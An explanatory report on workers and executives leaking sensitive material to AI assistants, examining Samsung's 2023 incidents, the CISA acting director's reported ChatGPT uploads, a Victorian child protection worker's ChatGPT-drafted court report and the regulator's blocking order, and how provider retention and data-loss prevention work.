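# Why experts and executives leak sensitive work material to AI tools

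## What happens when work material is pasted into an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, answers typed prompts and accepts pasted text and uploaded files. People use these tools at work to fix code, summarise meetings and redraft documents. Some paste in personal records, source code, contracts, passwords and other sensitive material, meaning information that an employer, a client or the law requires them to keep within set limits. Security professionals and executives paste in such material too. One of the best-known cases occurred at Samsung Electronics in the spring of 2023.

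### Samsung, 2023 to 2026

Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces because it feared leaks. On 11 March 2023, its chip division, Device Solutions, lifted the block so that staff could keep up with the technology, and told them in a notice not to enter private information. Jeong (2023) reported in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, an article for the magazine Economist Korea, that the company had found three incidents in less than 20 days.

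One employee hit an error in a program that downloads measurement data on chip-making facilities, pasted all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. A second pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. The third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to turn the transcript into minutes. The contents of that meeting had therefore passed through Naver's software before they reached OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

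The details come from Jeong's report. A Samsung official declined to confirm them, and Gordon (2023) noted in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that Samsung's memo to staff about a month later mentioned a leak to a chatbot without specifics. Jeong also wrote that the code had become training data for an American company, but this was an inference from OpenAI's general practice of training on conversations. Samsung made a narrower claim in its own notice to staff, that the text was now on an outside server and the company could not get it back.

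Samsung first responded by capping each prompt at 1,024 bytes, which is about a thousand characters of code or 340 Korean syllables in the common UTF-8 encoding. That is enough for a short function but not for a whole program or a meeting transcript. The cap limited only the length of each prompt, so an employee could still paste in a password or send a long file in pieces.

A ban followed on 28 April, mainly affecting a different division. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, reported that Samsung barred staff of Device eXperience, which makes phones and appliances, from using ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot on devices at work, and from typing company information into such tools anywhere else. Jeong had reported in March that the division already prohibited ChatGPT, so the April ban may have widened an existing rule. The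 chip division sharply reduced its use but did not ban the tools completely. Samsung threatened violators with dismissal and later described the ban as temporary. In a company survey that April, 65% of respondents said generative AI tools posed a security risk.

For the next three years, Samsung steered its staff towards Gauss, its own AI platform. The policy changed in June 2026. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that the phone and appliance division would allow all three services from 12 June, while the chip division had not yet set a date. On 21 June, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that it would supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and to the phone and appliance division worldwide. Samsung was now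 inviting staff to use a product it had once restricted, but under a different kind of account.

### From the browser to the provider

When an employee pastes a client's contract into ChatGPT from a personal account, the text normally stays on the employee's computer until the employee presses send. Even before then, any browser extension with permission to read the page can copy it, as can monitoring software the employer has installed. On sending, the browser encrypts the text and passes it to the provider's servers. Encryption protects the contract from eavesdroppers on the way, but not from the provider, whose servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it.

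The provider then keeps a copy of the material. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, unless an employer's retention policy removes it first. A deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, and deletion does not cover a chat that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. This second exception matters more for work material than for private chats, because a contract or program can still reveal secrets when nobody can tell who pasted it. If an uploaded file was saved to the account's file library, that copy remains after the chat is deleted.

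People may read the text as well. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs this access and restricts it to people who need it. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

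Training is the last possible stage, and the one that worried people most in 2023. It adjusts the numbers inside a model to fit a very large collection of text. A pasted contract becomes part of this process only if the provider includes the chat in a later training set. CIO Dive described the fear at the time that the model might absorb proprietary information and repeat it to another user. The reports on Samsung describe no such case. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) says the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Those steps would do little for Samsung, though, since code that measures chip equipment need not contain any personal information.

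### Personal and company accounts

How much of this applies depends on whether the worker uses a personal account, which the employer doesn't oversee, or a company account, which runs under the employer's contract with the provider.

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts (Free, Plus and Pro) unless the user opts out in the settings, according to its help page *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out applies only to new conversations, so it does not cover a contract pasted the day before. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare unless the organisation chooses to share it. The same default applies to the API, which other software uses to call the model.

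Text pasted into a company account is still stored on the provider's systems, but the employer, rather than the employee, controls it. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users that an employer's administrator may be able to access, export, audit and retain what they enter. Employers can also limit how long chats are kept. As of October 2025, for instance, Anthropic let organisations on Claude Enterprise set their own retention period, with a minimum of 30 days. Employees who don't want their boss to read their prompts therefore have a reason to use a personal account, which gives the employer's material less protection.

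An employee can sign up for a consumer plan with a work email address, but that doesn't make it a company account. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI may then tell the employer that the account exists, for example so that the employer can add it to a business account. Until the employer does so, the employee may well wrongly believe that the employer's contract covers what they paste.

### How stored text reaches other people

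Once text is on a provider's server, the employer no longer controls it. Outsiders cannot read it yet, but they could gain access in several ways.

The user may publish the pasted material by sharing a ChatGPT link to the conversation. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* describes such links as a way to let teammates view particular chats, but anyone who has a link to a chat in a personal account can generally open it. A user who shares a conversation for its last answer also shares the document pasted at the start.

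Chats stay in an account until someone deletes them, so a thief who gets into the account can read months of pasted material at once. The thief may not need the password. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at LayerX, a security company that Akamai has since bought, using a rogue extension for Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The extension could read the keys and session tokens that Cursor kept in a database on the user's machine and send them to an attacker. An attacker with a valid token can pose as the developer, which exposes the developer's code and prompts. Akamai reports no victims of this flaw.

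Browser extensions are a more direct way to get at chats, because many of them can read whatever page the user has open. LayerX found that 73% of the AI extensions it saw installed requested permissions that it rated high or critical. About 42% of them requested permission to run scripts, compared with 15% of all extensions. These figures measure the opportunity for misuse. Most extensions with wide permissions presumably need them for their ordinary work, but a malicious owner, or someone who hijacks the extension later, gets the same access.

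Courts can also stop a provider from deleting chats. In the lawsuit that the New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats, including ones it would otherwise have erased within 30 days. OpenAI publicly objected to the demand and wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data. An employee who had pasted a contract into a chat and then deleted it had no say in whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI's privacy policy also provides for keeping a particular user's data when a subpoena requires it.

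Providers sometimes expose user data by mistake. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let a small percentage of ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Even a title can reveal a lot if the chat is about a merger or a dismissal. CIO Dive reported that the same bug exposed payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

### How data-loss prevention works

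Employers can use data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing text and files, to catch sensitive material before it leaves. The inspection has to happen on the device, in the browser or at a network gateway that decrypts the traffic, because the software can't read encrypted text. DLP on a work laptop therefore can't stop an employee from typing the same text into a personal phone.

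The simplest way to detect sensitive material is to look for patterns. A rule can pick out any run of 16 digits as a possible payment card number and then test it. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine and adds everything up. For a genuine card number, the total is divisible by ten. A random run of digits passes only one time in ten, so the test removes most false alarms. Similar rules find national identity numbers and passwords in standard formats, and the software can also check text against a list of project names or medical terms. These methods miss a paragraph of strategy that contains none of the listed terms or patterns.

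Fingerprinting detects text copied from known documents. The employer registers the files it wants to protect, and the software splits each one into short, overlapping stretches of text and converts each stretch into a number called a hash. It does the same to whatever an employee is about to send and compares the two sets of hashes. This catches a paragraph copied from a registered contract even when the file name and the rest of the text are gone. It misses thorough paraphrases and unregistered documents, such as the minutes of that morning's meeting.

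Classifiers are meant to fill that gap. A classifier is a statistical model trained on examples of, say, source code, legal contracts and harmless text, which scores new text by how closely it resembles each kind. It can therefore flag a program that was not in its training examples. If the employer sets the threshold for flagging text too low, the software interrupts people over harmless drafts, and if the threshold is too high, it misses real secrets. A classifier also cannot distinguish a confidential contract from a template on a public website by the words alone.

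Akamai argues that older DLP works poorly with AI assistants because it was designed for whole files moving through email and cloud storage, while employees now give away information in fragments over many prompts, each harmless by itself. This is plausible, but Akamai has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the newer kind of product.

When the software finds something, it can log the event, warn the employee or block the submission. Logging doesn't interrupt the employee, and it gives the employer a record after the text has gone. A warning, which vendors call coaching, is a message that asks the employee to reconsider. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a tool that uses warnings for a related problem, which is staff installing AI agents (programs that act on a computer under a model's direction) without approval. When the tool finds an agent, it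 shows a notice that the user must acknowledge, and it records the acknowledgement. It doesn't block anything or read content, so an employer could use it to learn that someone runs an agent but not what they gave it. Whether warnings or blocks reduce leaks is a separate question.

### Unapproved use, submission, leak and harm

Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating unapproved use, submissions, leaks and harm. Unapproved use, or shadow AI, means using an AI tool for work without the employer's approval. A submission means putting sensitive material into an AI tool, approved or not. A leak is a submission that takes the material outside the limits set for it. Harm is a demonstrated consequence, such as misuse, a fine, or injury to the people the material describes.

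Suppose the employee with the client's contract works at a firm that allows only company accounts. If she asks a chatbot on her personal account what "indemnity" means, her use is unapproved, but she has submitted nothing sensitive. If she pastes the contract into the company account with the firm's and the client's permission, she has submitted sensitive material without leaking it. If she pastes it into her personal account, she has leaked it. The leak may still cause no harm if nobody ever opens the chat and no regulator or client acts on the leak.

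The four do not always come in that order, either. Samsung's chip engineers leaked source code through a tool that their division had approved less than three weeks earlier. Even so, Canale and Soulis cite Samsung as proof that the risk of shadow AI "is not hypothetical". The OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) goes further and classes the event as leading directly to harm, though it is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the organisation's official view. The reporting establishes three leaks. Samsung lost control of the text, which is serious for a chipmaker, but no report shows that a competitor obtained it or that anyone used it.

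Most of the figures on this subject come from companies that sell monitoring software. They have data that hardly anyone else has, because their products run in the browser where the pasting happens. They also benefit when the problem looks large, which can affect what they count and what they call it. Akamai's report, for example, labels the 47% of workplace AI conversations that run through personal accounts as shadow AI, although some employers may allow such accounts and many of the conversations may contain nothing sensitive. Its chapter on data leaks doesn't count leaks, or even submissions.

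The report describes another of its figures inconsistently. The text states that 14.4% of enterprise AI conversations took place under a work email address tied to a personal subscription, but the accompanying chart gives 14.4% as a share of the conversations under work addresses, which are only 53% of the total. If the chart is right, the share of all conversations is under 8%. The report adds that the data in those accounts was going into model training, whereas under OpenAI's terms that depends on the user's settings. The underlying records may be accurate, but the report's descriptions of them need checking each time.

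### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" is also a loose word, and three kinds of expertise are relevant to pasting a document into an AI assistant. Security experts know how information escapes from an organisation and which controls exist to stop it. Lawyers, doctors, social workers and peer reviewers are experts in a second sense, because their profession or role carries duties of confidentiality and they know what they may disclose and to whom. AI experts know how models work and how developers train them.

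A security specialist handling the client's contract would ask where the text goes, a lawyer would ask whether the client has agreed, and an AI researcher would ask whether the model will train on it. Each can answer their own question correctly and still leak the contract. An AI researcher may understand training in detail but never have read the product's retention terms, and a lawyer may know the duty to the client thoroughly but assume that a chatbot works like a word processor. Samsung's engineers evidently knew how to program, but the reports do not describe them as experts in security, law or AI. An executive can have authority over a company's most sensitive material without training in any of these fields.

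## The acting head of the US cyber defence agency and ChatGPT

Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reportedly uploaded restricted government documents to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. CISA helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure against hackers. Politico broke the story on 27 January 2026, citing four anonymous officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT but did not say in its press statement whether he had uploaded the documents.

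### From the exception to the reassignment

Gottumukkala had been chief information officer of South Dakota while Kristi Noem was governor. In May 2025 Noem, by then secretary of homeland security, made him CISA's deputy director. He was also the agency's acting head, because it had no confirmed director.

DHS was tightening its rules on AI at about that time. Since 2023 it had let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools, but only with publicly available information, as Boyce explained in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024). By June 2025 a new policy had ended that permission. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) told members of the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, to stop using commercial AI tools for work immediately and cancel any subscriptions.

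TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) retells the officials' account. They said Gottumukkala asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived, when DHS blocked it for most employees, and then uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only". DHS uses this label for material that is sensitive but not classified, and its policy on safeguarding such material is *Management Directive 11042.1 Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2015).

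The uploads set off several automated security alerts, and senior DHS officials began a review of whether the uploads had damaged government security or broken department rules. The department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala went over what he had uploaded with senior DHS officials and discussed the proper handling of such documents with CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel. DHS policy calls for an investigation after such an exposure, followed by a decision on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. Nobody has published the outcome.

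DHS removed Gottumukkala from CISA on 26 February 2026, a month after Politico's report, and made him director of strategic implementation at its headquarters. Nick Andersen, who had led CISA's cybersecurity division, replaced him as acting director, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). A DHS official told Cybersecurity Dive that Gottumukkala had "done a remarkable job in a thankless task". The outlet listed the ChatGPT episode among several controversies during his tenure but did not report that it caused the move.

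### What CISA confirmed and what the officials said

Many outlets carried the story, but they were mostly repeating Politico, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how well supported it is. Some of the claims also have more people vouching for them than others.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT | CISA, on the record |
| He last used it in mid-July 2025 | CISA, on the record |
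| The uploads set off alerts and a DHS review | Four anonymous officials |
| He personally asked for the exception | Three of the four |
| He went over the uploads with senior DHS officials | Two of the four |
| Several alerts came in the first week of August alone | One official |
| He "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and "then he abused it" | One official |

Some people at the agency had reasons to want Gottumukkala gone. At least six career staff went on leave after a polygraph test that, according to DHS, he had requested and failed. He told Congress he did not accept that description. He was also at odds for months with CISA's chief information officer, who lost his post hours before Gottumukkala did. These conflicts don't show that the four officials had a grudge, or that they worked at CISA rather than elsewhere in DHS, but they make documents more useful as evidence than further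 anonymous quotes. CISA's confirmation of the exception independently supports part of the officials' account, but not their claims about the uploads.

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July under a temporary exception "granted to some employees". Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, pointed out that this did not fit with alerts in August. Both dates could be right if the monitoring software recorded the uploads in July and raised the alerts later, for example after a delayed scan. If the alerts were immediate, either Gottumukkala was still using ChatGPT after the date CISA gave or one of the dates is wrong. The time stamps on the alerts would probably show which explanation is right.

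McCarthy also said that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", but did not explain what the controls were. They could have been the monitoring that raised the alerts, a special account, or rules about what he could enter. His use of ChatGPT was approved, so this was not shadow AI, but whether it was a leak depends on what the exception allowed. Under the older DHS rule, employees could give ChatGPT only public information. If the exception restored that rule for Gottumukkala, the contracting documents were not covered and uploading them was a leak. If it covered restricted documents, the upload was allowed, and someone at CISA or DHS had made a questionable decision in granting the exception.

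Press accounts also suggested a wider exposure than anyone has shown. TechRepublic mentioned ChatGPT's more than 800 million users, and The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* warned of potential exposure to nearly a billion. Uploads go to OpenAI, and no report describes a shared link, a stolen account or any other way the documents reached anyone else. The officials called the tool the "public version" of ChatGPT, but the reports do not specify the subscription or privacy settings, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could train on the documents.

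### Senator Grassley's questions

On 5 February 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions and asked for answers by 19 February. The questions are a good guide to what the public still does not know.

1. Is Politico's reporting accurate? Grassley wanted a response to each allegation. CISA has confirmed the permission and disputed the timing, but its press statement did not deal with the uploads.
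2. Why did Gottumukkala seek permission, and on what basis did he get it? McCarthy spoke of CISA's commitment to "harnessing AI and other cutting-edge technologies", which is a general policy. She did not name a task for which he needed ChatGPT.
3. What did "short-term and limited" mean, and how much did he actually use the tool? CISA has given an end date but no start date, number of sessions or list of permitted material.
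4. Did anyone give him guidance on the scope of his use? The answer would show whether he ignored a rule or never received one.
5. Which documents did he upload? Grassley asked for a list and copies. The press accounts give only their general subject and their marking.
6. What did the internal review find? Grassley asked for an unredacted copy. Without it, nobody outside the government can tell whether the reviewers found harm, ruled it out or reached no conclusion.
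7. Has anyone asked OpenAI to remove the documents? CISA's statement did not mention any such request.
8. Has he continued to use the public version for government business, and does he plan to? CISA's mid-July date implies that he had stopped by then, but not that he had ruled out using it again.

Grassley did not ask what kind of account Gottumukkala used or whether its training setting was on, although CISA could answer both questions without releasing the documents.

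The advocacy group Public Citizen called for a public hearing in *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*. Gottumukkala left CISA a week after the deadline for his answers. As of December 2026, no reply to Grassley appears to be public, though CISA may have replied privately. There also appears to be no public finding by an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside a department.

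In a second letter, dated 11 June and addressed to Andersen, Grassley (2026) still referred to "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information. The letter was mainly about a different incident, in which a contractor's employee reportedly kept CISA passwords and cloud keys in a public folder on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. At least two security companies found the folder and alerted CISA, and some of the keys reportedly still worked 48 hours after the folder went offline. Anyone who found the folder could have copied working credentials, whereas no outsider has reported seeing the documents in the ChatGPT case.

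### The exception, the internal chatbot and the alerts

The acting head of the agency clearly had an exception, but how much his rank helped him get it is less certain. The official who said he "forced CISA's hand" described pressure from above, whereas CISA said other employees had exceptions too. Staff would plausibly struggle to refuse their own acting director, but CISA has not released the figures needed to test that, such as how many people asked for an exception, what positions they held and how many it turned down.

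He may also have had a safer option. In December 2024 DHS launched DHSChat, an internal chatbot, for about 19,000 headquarters employees and selected pilot users in ten of its agencies. According to TechRepublic, it was set up to keep users' input inside federal networks. By late June 2025 everyone in the Coast Guard could use it. Murray told them they could enter "for official use only" material and upload up to 20 documents. MyCG's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* also lists personal information and law enforcement material among the data DHSChat accepted.

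DHS had a tool for the kind of document Gottumukkala reportedly uploaded, and at least one part of the department had cleared it for that purpose. The Coast Guard's guidance does not show that CISA staff had the same access that summer. The head of a DHS agency could presumably have obtained an account, but no source reports whether he had one, tried the tool or found it inadequate. It is therefore premature to conclude that he rejected a safe tool because ChatGPT was better.

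The alerts are the best evidence in the case about technical controls. The officials said they did not stop the documents from reaching ChatGPT. It is unclear from the reports whether Gottumukkala saw a warning on his screen or only security staff were alerted. Several alerts in a week might mean that he kept uploading after the first one, or that a single upload triggered more than one alert.

CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, and the exception presumably lifted that block for Gottumukkala. The documents reportedly carried a standard marking, so a simple pattern rule could have let him use ChatGPT while still blocking any readable file that contained the words "for official use only", though it might have missed a scanned page. If DHS had such a rule, it evidently did not stop these files. The monitoring apparently led to a review, but DHS could respond only after OpenAI had the documents.

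Freestone (2026), in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, concludes that approving a tool is different from governing everything people do with it. The case fits that description well because CISA could account publicly for the permission but has not explained which documents it covered.

### Was he a highly trained user doing routine work?

Later accounts have added details that the evidence does not support. Freestone links to Grassley's first letter for the claim that Gottumukkala uploaded at least four documents, but Grassley gave no number. The mistake may come from Politico's report, which relied on four officials. Freestone also merges two conflicting dates into a single period, placing the uploads between mid-July and early August. Public Citizen wrote that Gottumukkala was authorised to upload the restricted documents, but CISA had said only that he had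 permission to use ChatGPT. Whether that permission covered those documents is one of the main unanswered questions.

Akamai's 2026 report goes furthest, describing the incident as an accidental release and a mistake by "a highly trained user" who was attempting "routine daily analysis". It uses the case to illustrate the claim that even security experts can leak data. Its only linked source for the incident is Politico's article.

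Gottumukkala had run a state government's information technology, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that he had no experience of cybersecurity leadership before he took charge of CISA. Thousands of DHS employees had received training when the department allowed commercial AI tools, but that was before he arrived, and no source reports what training he had on AI or on restricted documents. The talks about proper handling, which took place after the uploads, may have been a formality, or his colleagues may have thought he needed the instruction.

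The idea that the work was routine has slightly more support. The DHS official who praised him after his removal credited him with "wrangling contracts" to save money, so contracting documents were probably part of his normal work. But the published accounts do not say what he asked ChatGPT to do with them. He might have wanted a summary, a price comparison or a demonstration of what the tool could do.

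It is also unclear whether he made a mistake in the sense Akamai means. If the three officials are right, he sought access to ChatGPT deliberately. He may then have misunderstood the limits of his permission, known them and ignored them, or believed with good reason that the documents were allowed. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and Akamai assumes that he misunderstood.

The case is stronger evidence about executives than about security experts. Gottumukkala led an agency full of specialists who could have told him where an uploaded file goes, but his position does not show that he knew this himself.

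## A child protection worker in Victoria and the regulator's order to block ChatGPT

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which enforces privacy law in the state's public sector, described the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). OVIC met senior staff and examined policies, audit logs and extracts from court reports. For the worker's own account, it relied on an interview by the worker's employer, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing. The worker has since resigned from the department.

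### How a lawyer noticed

The report concerned a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders and needed the report to decide on longer-term protection. Such reports assess the risks to a child and the parents' ability to provide care. The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report before it went to the court.

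About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a legal representative of the department read the report and found the language odd and the risk assessment weak. The representative suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT and alerted the child protection office.

In the worst error, the report listed a doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development, after explaining earlier that the father had used it for sexual purposes. Department staff also found American spelling, sentences that made no sense, and violent sexual behaviour described as "alleged misconduct". Overall, the report made the child's home seem safer than it was. The department withdrew it and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

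### What the worker entered

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. The worker denied entering personal information, claiming to have removed names and identifying details first. But colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names while showing them how to use ChatGPT.

Nobody could check directly what staff had typed into ChatGPT, because the department's logs recorded only who opened the website. OVIC treats this as a feature of ChatGPT, but it was also a limit of the department's monitoring, since data loss prevention software or a company account could have given the department a record of the text.

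OVIC therefore concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other personal information about the child, the parents and a carer. The passages that appeared to be ChatGPT's work were full of names. Someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every identifying detail and then restored them all, and someone that careful would probably have noticed the error about the doll. This is a well-supported inference. OVIC added that removing names is not always enough, since the remaining details can still identify a family.

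The leak distressed the parents and the carer, who variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when the department told them about it. There is no evidence that anyone misused the information.

### Use by colleagues and the wider department

The worker reported using ChatGPT for about a month, including for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports. Colleagues said the team had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer. None admitted using ChatGPT themselves.

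Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. In 100 of them, they found signs of possible ChatGPT use, such as overly positive descriptions, unusually sophisticated language and American phrasing. One document described a family home with "overflowing trash cans" and "a musty odor". Such signs are weak evidence. The reviewers were also looking for poor practice in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or a careless colleague. OVIC mentions no comparison with files written before ChatGPT existed, which would have shown how often the same signs appear in human writing.

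OVIC read nine documents from the review. It thought they indicated that ChatGPT had been used beyond the original court report, and that staff had probably entered personal information. None of the nine distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the original report had.

The department also searched its logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device, though some may not have entered any text. In April 2024 the chief information officer asked them all by email for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten replied, mentioning tasks such as translation, essay writing and a macro for Outlook, but anyone who had pasted in a case file had little reason to answer.

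Peta McCannon, the department's secretary, nevertheless called the court report an isolated incident and said the use of generative AI was "not prolific". The department had no record of what staff had typed, so it could not know whether the leak was isolated. McCannon also wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work, but OVIC responded that it had.

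### Why OVIC judged the guidance inadequate

Victorian privacy law requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and protect it from unauthorised disclosure. OVIC therefore examined the worker's actions and what the department had done to prevent such an incident.

At the time of the incident, the department had an acceptable use policy, online courses on privacy, security and human rights, a statement of its values and the public service code of conduct. It had no specific rules on AI tools and no technical restrictions on them. The department argued that the worker had broken several parts of the acceptable use policy. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to work out from general rules whether or how they could use a new kind of tool. The department had discussed the risks of generative AI in three sessions in May 2023, but only with managers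 and leaders, who were supposed to raise the subject with their teams.

After the incident, the department issued guidance on 25 October 2023 telling staff not to enter client or case information into public AI tools or use them for child protection queries. OVIC considered the content broadly fit for purpose, but noted that the guidance weakened these prohibitions by telling staff to do their own risk assessment, and that it gave no real examples of good or bad use.

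About 550 people attended the first of two lunchtime talks, which dealt mostly with phishing. About 500 attended the second, which was largely about how hackers use AI but also covered the new guidance and ChatGPT's privacy settings. The department also began checking its logs for visits to AI tools and sending automatic reminders of the rules to users who visited them. It could block websites, but OVIC found no evidence that it had blocked any AI tool.

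OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The department could not see whether staff followed its guidance, and a mistake could affect whether a child went back to a dangerous home. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they don't show that the guidance had failed, because the worker drafted the court report before the guidance came out and OVIC had no measure of what staff entered afterwards.

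### The order and its end date

On 3 September 2024 Rachel Dixon, OVIC's deputy commissioner for privacy and data protection, served the department with a compliance notice. Disobeying such a notice is a criminal offence. After a short extension, the department had until 24 September to tell child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools in their official duties.

By 5 November 2024, the department also had to block 15 named tools for those staff. The list included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and writing aids such as Grammarly and QuillBot, but not the AI features built into common search engines. The department had to scan regularly for similar new tools and report to OVIC every six months on how well the measures worked. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026.

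The order applied only to child protection staff, although OVIC noted that many other parts of the department also handle personal information. It required the department to block the tools' internet addresses. Like DLP on a work laptop, this block does not cover personal phones.

The order also covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which staff can use through a company account. A company account reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't prevent errors such as misjudging a doll. The department agreed that poorly checked output was a significant risk even with secure, approved tools. The order was therefore about accuracy as well as leaks, and it wasn't a finding that company accounts are as likely to leak data as personal ones.

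OVIC said the department could apply to have the restrictions changed if models became better at understanding context or if its own controls improved. Models have improved greatly since 2023, which weakens the argument about accuracy but doesn't change who holds the text once someone has pasted it.

As of December 2026, neither OVIC nor the department appears to have announced what happened when the order reached its end date. The department could have kept the blocks voluntarily, and the underlying privacy law still applies. In June 2026, OVIC warned the whole Victorian public sector in *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* that entering personal information into public AI tools may break the rules on disclosure, security and sending data out of the state.

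### What training in confidentiality achieved

Child protection staff handle some of the most private information a government holds. The worker claimed to have removed names, which suggests they knew clients' identities needed protecting, whether or not the claim was true. Colleagues subject to the same rules reportedly saw the worker enter clients' names into ChatGPT, and OVIC does not report that any of them raised the alarm. General confidentiality training evidently did not prevent this leak, though OVIC does not say whether the worker had completed the online courses. The training may have prevented other leaks, but OVIC did not compare trained staff with untrained staff.

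Professional knowledge later helped expose the leak. The legal representative knew how a court report should read and what a sound risk assessment contains, and so recognised a bad one. The leak came to light only because the writing was poor. If the report had reflected the significance of the doll and been written in plain Australian English, it might well have passed, and the department might never have learned that the family's details were on OpenAI's servers.

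### New South Wales and Eindhoven

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The people listed had applied to a programme that buys back flood-prone homes or helps pay to rebuild or raise them. The agency disclosed the upload more than six months later, on a public holiday. It said then that up to 3,000 people were affected, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*.

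Forensic analysts later concluded that the breach affected 2,031 people, the agency reported in *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. The agency found no evidence that the data was publicly available or that a third party had accessed it. Its account does not explain how it discovered the upload or what the worker wanted ChatGPT to do.

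The agency then expanded its mandatory training, wrote new privacy policies and added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. It also limited manual downloads from its core systems. The download limits act at an earlier step than the other changes, because workers can't upload thousands of records to ChatGPT or anywhere else if they can't export them first.

The Dutch city of Eindhoven found, through an analysis covering 30 days, that staff had uploaded many files containing personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites, according to *Privacy and LLMs*, a post by Lintermans on a marketing blog. The city reported the leak to the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), on 23 October 2025. It then blocked public AI sites, allowed only Copilot and tightened its monitoring. Victoria's child protection staff were barred from using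 Copilot at the time, but Eindhoven's main concern was where the files went.

The number of people affected in Eindhoven is uncertain. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, an article for the Dutch law firm Ploum, described the scope as unclear and attributed the uploads to ignorance and convenience rather than malice. That explanation is plausible, but upload records show only which files staff sent, not why. A 30-day sample also gives little information about what staff uploaded before it began.

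### Why known cases are a skewed sample

OVIC's account does not suggest that the Victorian department knew of any such leak before its legal representative read the court report. The department then reviewed one unit's files and found 100 possible cases of ChatGPT use, so an organisation that reports no leaks may simply not have looked for them.

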